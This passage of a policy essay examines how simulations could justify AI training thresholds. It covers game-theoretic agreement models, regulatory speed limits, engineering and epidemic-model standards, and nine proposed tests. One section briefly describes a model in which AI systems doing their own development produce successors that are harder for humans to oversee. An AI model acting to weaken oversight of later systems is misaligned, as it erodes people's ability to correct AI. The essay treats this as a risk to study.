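Inspection at a rate of m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 findings a month. The time to respond must therefore be at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that after month 18.9, and from then on the agreement no longer leaves both countries better off than a race.

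| Change to the main case | Last month in which an agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The rival needs two months to restart after a finding | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 19.1 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
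| The leader would win 60 percent of control in a race, instead of half | 2.9 |
| The follower has equal compute and copies nothing | Never supportable |
| Catastrophe risks taken from the takeoff scenario | 10.4, starting only at month 6.1 |
| The same, with a full-speed risk of 25 percent | 0.1 |

The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile with the headline figure. In the game's main case, the assumed risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries cooperate and 40 percent if they race. In the same paper's takeoff scenario, the risks are 2.3 and 80 percent. A race in the takeoff scenario is so dangerous that the leader would at first let a cheating rival go ahead. The leader's threat to resume development therefore isn't credible until safety research has made a race less deadly.

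The payoffs and the inspection cost are not based on measurements. Gan says there is no evidence for the values that countries place on survival and control, and the inspection cost of 27 is not in units that an inspectorate could compare with a budget. The required response time is proportional to that cost, so a negotiator could move the date by months in either direction by choosing a different cost, without contradicting any evidence.

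In the calibration, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but once the pause ends, the leader still reaches the final level of capability first. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

The general result is more useful than the date. If capability stays frozen while compute keeps growing, and nothing else changes, the time to respond shrinks towards zero, so an agreement with fixed terms eventually stops being supportable. Negotiators can tighten inspections over time, as Gan suggests. An agreement that also stopped the growth of compute would keep the response time from shrinking in this way.

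### Rules that need less calibration

A regulator can also look for a rule that works reasonably well whatever the unknown numbers are. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator facing a company whose technology may be good or dangerous. The company learns which it is by waiting and by scaling the technology up, which is irreversible. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but may suffer less than society from a bad outcome or gain more from a good one.

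The proposed rule is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It makes that path the company's upper limit and updates it as evidence arrives.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences their model allows it to have. If the company knows nothing extra, the regulator can't improve on its own best path. A company that chooses to go slower does so because waiting may reveal bad news, and society benefits from that caution too. They also prove that, when there are finitely many levels of technology, this is the only such rule that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

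Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reaches a similar result when the danger can be discovered only through development. In that case, a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota gives the best worst-case outcome, and other rules can perform extremely badly. If the regulator also learns, the quota should change with its beliefs.

Given these results, the regulator doesn't need to know what the company knows or wants, but how high it should set the limit still depends on its own beliefs and values. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each unit of scale brings a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 9 if it is dangerous, and that the regulator learns nothing by waiting. It should then allow scaling whenever it puts the chance of danger below 10 percent. If the loss is 99, the chance must be below 1 percent. The model has a single company and no rival country,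 so it doesn't include the deadline that Gan's results depend on.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) instead proposes waiting for an observable event, and shifting compute only once automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. The institute hopes concrete thresholds would help people who disagree about the future to compromise, since those who expect little automation would also expect the rule never to take effect.

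Such a rule needs no estimate of how long takeoff will last or how productive safety research is, but it does need an agreed measure. When the institute published its report in August 2026, Anthropic's benchmarks showed AI capabilities growing faster than before, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speedup. Somebody must also judge how much automation is dangerous, which the institute leaves to later analysis.

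The rule must also take effect quickly. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed laboratory covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months of takeoff, and three quarters of the danger falls in those months. If takeoff were similar, a regulator relying on quarterly reports could receive the decisive one after most of the risk had passed. The threshold would have to be low enough for companies to cross it much earlier, while people still do much of the research.

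## Standards for simulations that inform public decisions

Engineers, drug regulators and governments have relied on simulations for decades, and many have agreed on standards for how much evidence a simulation needs before anyone acts on it. Most of the requirements also apply to simulations used to set AI thresholds, though the standards were written for other purposes.

### Testing in proportion to the stakes

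The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices, in 2018. It bases the amount of testing on "model risk", which combines how much a decision relies on the simulation with how much harm a wrong decision could do. If a manufacturer uses a simulation alongside animal tests to show that an implant won't break, the decision may rely little on the simulation. If the simulation is the only evidence and a broken implant could kill the patient, both the reliance and the potential harm are high.

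The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its guidance on V&V 40 and explained it in a webinar, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024). A manufacturer starts with a specific question, such as whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The manufacturer then defines the simulation's role in answering the question and assesses the model risk. Before doing any checks, it sets a target for each kind and explains why meeting the targets would be enough. One physical test sample may do for a low-risk model, while a high-risk model may need enough samples for a statistical comparison. After the checks, the manufacturer judges whether the evidence is sufficient.

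In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) applied V&V 40 to two uses of one simulation of the metal plates that hold broken ribs together. In the first use, the simulation is the only evidence that extra screw holes don't weaken a plate. In the second, it supplements physical tests of plates with new shapes. A broken plate would do moderate harm in either case, so the uses differ only in how much the simulation influences the decision. Park and Lee set targets for 23 aspects of credibility and, for simplicity, held both uses to the stricter targets.

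The simulation matched bending tests to within 5 percent and predicted that extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2 percent, which is much smaller than the simulation's error. The comparison may still be sound, because errors that affect both designs equally cancel out. Park and Lee did not test the plates with extra holes, and they say that doing so would add useful evidence. They also limit their conclusions to one family of titanium plates in one kind of bending test.

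NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grew out of the agency's response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. NASA rates influence and consequence on five-point scales. A simulation's influence is "controlling" if there are no data from the real system or a similar one and no other model to compare it with. A consequence is "catastrophic" if it includes death or permanent disability. A simulation with both ratings is a clear candidate for meeting all 43 of the standard's requirements. A simulation would fall in the same category if it were the only basis for a training cap meant to prevent mass deaths.

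NASA also grades the evidence for a simulation from 0 to 4 on eleven factors. Three of them matter most for a threshold:

| Level | Comparison with the real world | Sensitivity analysis | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All outputs match the real system across its full operating range | Covers more than half of the parameters and many combinations | Outside reviewers approve the work and reproduce the results |
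| 3 | All important outputs match the real system in a representative environment | Covers 20 to 50 percent of the parameters and some combinations | Outside reviewers approve the work |
| 2 | Some important outputs match a similar system | Covers less than 20 percent of the parameters and no combinations | Formal internal review |
| 1 | The model is sound on paper | Estimated from similar problems | Informal internal review |
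| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

NASA tells users not to combine the grades, so excellent code can't make up for missing validation. A simulation of AI takeoff could in principle reach level 4 for sensitivity analysis and review. But the period that matters most for a safety bound comes after AI has automated its own research, and the simulation can't get past level 1 for validation in that period because there is nothing to compare it with.

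The FDA's device guidance covers only models built from first principles, such as Newton's laws, which engineers have good reason to trust even in untested conditions. Models of AI progress have no comparable laws. Their equations for research output come largely from economics, where the same formula can fit one industry and fail in another, so they need more testing against data than a model of a metal plate does.

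In Britain, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) sets out how civil servants should check analysis of every kind, from spreadsheets to AI. More checking is needed when a decision relies heavily on one analysis, when the method is new and when the public could be seriously affected. Even simple work must be formally checked by someone other than the person who did it. If the risk from an error is high, officials must add checks or consider stopping the work. If they go ahead anyway, whoever commissioned the work should fully understand the risk.

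### The epidemic model with triggers

A simulation produced numerical policy triggers early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. Their program, later named CovidSim, simulates individuals who infect one another at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. The program predicted 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if each case infected 2.4 others on average and nobody changed their behaviour.

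Ferguson and colleagues also simulated restrictions that switch on and off. In their main illustration, schools and universities close and everyone reduces their social contacts once intensive-care units admit more than 100 COVID-19 patients in a week. The restrictions end when weekly admissions fall below 50, and would be in force about two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived. The researchers tried "on" triggers from 60 to 400 weekly admissions. With 2.4 infections per case and all their measures in use, the lowest trigger led to 8,700 simulated deaths over two years and the highest to 39,000.

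A rule that closes schools when intensive care admissions reach 100 a week depends less on the model than a fixed date does, because a faster epidemic reaches the trigger sooner. But people infected just before the schools close may reach intensive care a week or two later, so admissions keep rising after the trigger. If they double every five days for two weeks, they grow sevenfold, to about 700 a week. Ferguson later told a parliamentary committee that the epidemic had been doubling every three to four days before lockdown. At 3.5 days, admissions would grow 16-fold, to 1,600 a week. The same trigger is therefore much less safe if the epidemic grows faster than the modellers assumed.

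The government closed schools and announced a lockdown within about a week of the report, though it did not adopt the admission numbers as an automatic rule. Outsiders could not inspect the code at the time. The Imperial group released a cleaned-up version that spring, and Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge used it to reproduce the report's main results. His reproduction showed that the published numbers came from the program, but not that they were good predictions.

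In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, Edeling and colleagues (2021) tested how uncertainty in the model's parameters affects its predictions. CovidSim has 940 parameters, too many to try in every combination, so they screened for those most likely to matter and used a method that spends most of its runs on the inputs found to have large effects. This left 19 parameters that strongly affected the results, and CovidSim could magnify the uncertainty in them by up to 300 percent. Three accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths: how long an infected person takes to become infectious, how soon people with symptoms isolate, and how much social distancing reduces contacts.

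Most of the CovidSim runs by Edeling and colleagues predicted more deaths under lockdown than Report 9 had. The average across runs was about twice Report 9's figure, and some totals were five or six times as high. The model also fitted the observed deaths poorly, even after they allowed for uncertain parameters. They concluded that the model's structure and the choice of scenarios need examining as well as the parameters.

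Some errors became visible long before that study. Hospitals counted admissions and deaths every day, so within weeks epidemiologists could compare the real growth rate with the assumed one. They could also see what share of patients died and, about two or three weeks after lockdown began, how much lockdown had reduced admissions. As a further check, they could look at Italy, where the epidemic was ahead of Britain's. By early June, the official UK death count had passed 40,000, more than the highest two-year total in the scenario with 2.4 infections per case.

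Rice and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, found that CovidSim would have forecast the first wave well with about 3.5 infections per case. They chose that number after the event, so the result is a calibration. But it suggests the modellers could have corrected much of the error in spring 2020 by updating one input.

AI regulators could track the growth of capability or efficiency almost as quickly, but they could not measure the danger of a given level of capability in the same way. Doctors learned how deadly the virus was from thousands of patients, whereas a safety bound for AI is supposed to prevent even the first catastrophe.

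### Sensitivity auditing and preconditions for use

Varying a model's inputs doesn't reveal whether the modeller asked the right question. Saltelli and colleagues (2013) therefore proposed sensitivity auditing in *What do I make of your latinorum?*. Auditors look for hidden assumptions, check whether mathematics is used to impress rather than explain, and ask who benefits from the choice of question. They also check whether the modellers understated the uncertainty of their inputs to keep the output precise enough to use.

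The AI Futures Project's example of a monthly risk cap shows why this is useful. In a sensitivity analysis, a modeller would vary the one-year delay that the project thinks the United States can tolerate. An auditor would also ask why the tolerable delay should determine how much risk the public has to accept, and who decided that it should.

Saltelli and colleagues also want modellers to vary inputs together instead of one at a time. Suppose a cap has a tenfold safety margin and depends on three estimates, each of which could be wrong by a factor of three. Changing one estimate shifts the result by at most a factor of three, so the cap looks safe in every test. If all three are wrong in the unsafe direction, the combined error is 27-fold and the cap fails.

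Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, focus on simulations that use language models to represent people. They point out that nobody can check a forecast for a policy that was never adopted. Accuracy on past events is therefore not enough to validate such a simulation. They propose three preconditions for using one: policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, the people simulated should help to design and check the simulation, and somebody must be accountable for it.

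Accountability is the most relevant of these to an AI threshold. Luo and colleagues want an official record of who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios, who validated it and what it can't capture. Whoever commissions the simulation should not control its validation, and the people affected need a formal way to challenge it. Those people would include developers who have to comply with an AI threshold and members of the public who would suffer if it were too high.

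Luo and colleagues also warn that an uncertain result can become a baseline for later models once it enters the official record. AI modellers already borrow from one another in this way. Kwa and Gan both did so openly, but a legislator who saw three models agree might not notice that they shared a source.

### Nine tests for an AI threshold

These standards suggest nine tests for a simulation proposed for setting an AI threshold. One example is a model by the research group EleutherAI, which simulates whether human oversight can keep up as AI does more of the work of building its successors. In the central estimate, the share of this work that is "uncooperative", meaning it makes later systems harder to oversee, settles at about 25 percent. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk. It calls the model a proof of concept for part of an early warning system and doesn't propose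 it as a basis for law.

1. The modeller states the purpose in advance. A suitable question would be whether developers could train an AI that automates its own research with less than 10²⁵ FLOP before 2029. The modeller should also list uses that the simulation can't support. For example, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate how companies, regulators and customers react to AI benchmarks, and say that their simulation generates hypotheses and does not make predictions. A regulator should not take a threshold from it.

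2. Reviewers can inspect the code and have checked it against known answers. Park and Lee, for instance, compared their software with an exact solution and found an error of 0.7 percent. Takeoff models also have special cases that can be solved by hand. In the AI Futures Model's equation for software efficiency, constant research effort and an h of 1 should make efficiency rise by the same amount every year. If the program gives exponential growth instead, it is leaving out the growing difficulty of research, as the project's earlier model did by mistake. When publishing the code would reveal trade secrets, reviewers can examine it in confidence.

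3. Every important input has a source. The Government Analysis Function recommends a log that records each assumption, its effect and reliability, who made it, why, and who approved it. EleutherAI admits that several of its most important inputs rest on weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments. Where there are no measurements, modellers can ask several experts separately and give more weight to those who do well on test questions with known answers. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method of this kind. It would help to identify overconfident experts, though someone who forecasts next year's AI progress well may still know little about takeoff.

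4. The simulation has predicted data that the modellers had not seen. For drug simulations, the FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) recommends writing down the analysis and the criteria for success before looking at the data. AI modellers could publish yearly forecasts of efficiency, research speed and the compute needed for particular tasks. Suppose that they make ten independent forecasts, each with a range that should contain the outcome 90 percent of the time. If the ranges are accurate, at least nine outcomes will fall inside with a probability of 74 percent. If the ranges really work only 60 percent of the time, the probability is below 5 percent. Predictions also need to be demanding. EleutherAI correctly predicted that newer audits would find more misbehaviour in the same AI models, but almost anyone who expects audits to improve would predict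 that. Its forecast that uncooperative behaviour will rise faster once AI does most of the development is a better test.

5. The sensitivity analysis covers the inputs, their combinations and the form of the equations. The modeller should report how often the threshold fails and which assumptions make it fail. In EleutherAI's model, halving the rate at which cooperative AI accidentally produces uncooperative successors is enough to bring the uncooperative share just below 10 percent. The verdict therefore depends on an input that nobody has measured well. No catastrophe has to happen for modellers to discover this, and it tells researchers what to measure next.

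6. Separately built models agree. A regulator could give two teams the same question, keep them from sharing equations or parameter estimates, and compare their answers only after both have finished. If the answers differ, the teams can swap inputs one by one to find out why. Until they resolve the difference, the regulator should use the stricter limit. Agreement would reduce the risk of one team's mistake deciding the threshold, but both teams could still share a belief that is common among AI researchers and wrong.

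7. Errors fall on the safe side. Engineers test an implant under the worst expected load rather than an average one. A modeller setting a training cap can likewise assume that algorithms improve quickly and that developers need little compute for experiments. The method can then be tried on capabilities that AI has already reached. Using only information from 2023, for example, the modeller would estimate the least compute needed for 20 later achievements, then check whether anyone managed with less. If nobody did, the failure rate is probably below 14 percent, provided that the cases are independent. That is still far too high for a catastrophe, and dangerous capabilities may behave differently. The modeller must also show that a stricter rule really is safer, since Gan's model includes cases in which slowing down raises the total risk.

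8. Independent reviewers have reproduced the work. At NASA's highest level, they repeat the validation themselves instead of just reading about it. A government could pay for this and give reviewers access to confidential laboratory data, as Anthropic did for METR. Few people study AI takeoff and many of them know one another, so the reviewers should include statisticians and modellers from other fields. The regulator should publish their objections along with the threshold, even if it decides to overrule them.

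9. A date or event forces a revision. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to record whether their work has a limited lifespan or stays valid only under certain conditions. If a safety margin will last 30 months and revising the rule takes six, work must start by month 24. Faster measured growth than the modeller assumed should bring the review forward. The law should also say what happens if the review is late, for instance that the cap falls automatically in line with measured efficiency. Otherwise an unsafe number could stay in force simply because nobody got round to changing it.

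### When there is no time to test

People who want limits on AI soon may object that these tests would take years. Perhaps no takeoff model could pass them all, and companies could keep training larger systems in the meantime. Someone who opposes any limit could demand one more study each time, as industries have done with other hazards. Deciding to wait for better evidence can be more dangerous than acting on the evidence available.

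During the pandemic, ministers could not have waited for the study by Edeling and colleagues, which was published about eleven months after Report 9. But ministers could see that hospitals were in danger without a 940-parameter model. If a country has 5,000 intensive-care beds and 100 COVID-19 patients in them, and that number doubles every five days, the beds will be full in about four weeks. That is a good reason to act quickly, even without a reliable way to choose between triggers of 60 and 400 admissions.

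A government can defend a precautionary limit on AI in the same way, and MIRI's argument for a low cap takes this form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-year limit would cause society a loss of 1 unit but prevent a loss of 1,000 units if the danger is real. The limit is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 0.1 percent. One adviser may put that chance at 1 percent and another at 50 percent, but both should support the limit. If the limit would prevent the loss only half the time, the chance would have to be above 0.2 percent, and both advisers should still support it.

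This approach doesn't settle exactly where the cap should be, so officials must present the number as a judgement, not a scientific result. They also need to estimate the limit's downsides, including lost benefits and the chance that developers in other countries will ignore it. If those downsides came to 100 units in the example instead of 1, the chance of danger would have to exceed 10 percent to justify the limit, and the two advisers would disagree.

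Officials can still use an untested simulation in a smaller role, because the standards are less strict when a decision rests mostly on other evidence. For example, a regulator could set a cap on precautionary grounds and use a simulation only to estimate how many inspectors to hire. When time is short, the Government Analysis Function advises analysts to check the riskiest parts first and tell decision-makers what remains unchecked.

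The tests apply equally to simulations that favour weaker rules. If a company uses a takeoff model to argue that training at 10²⁷ FLOP is safe, the model strongly influences a decision that could be catastrophic if wrong, so it should meet the same standards as a model used to justify a ban. Otherwise, each side could reject the other's simulations as untested while relying on untested simulations of its own.
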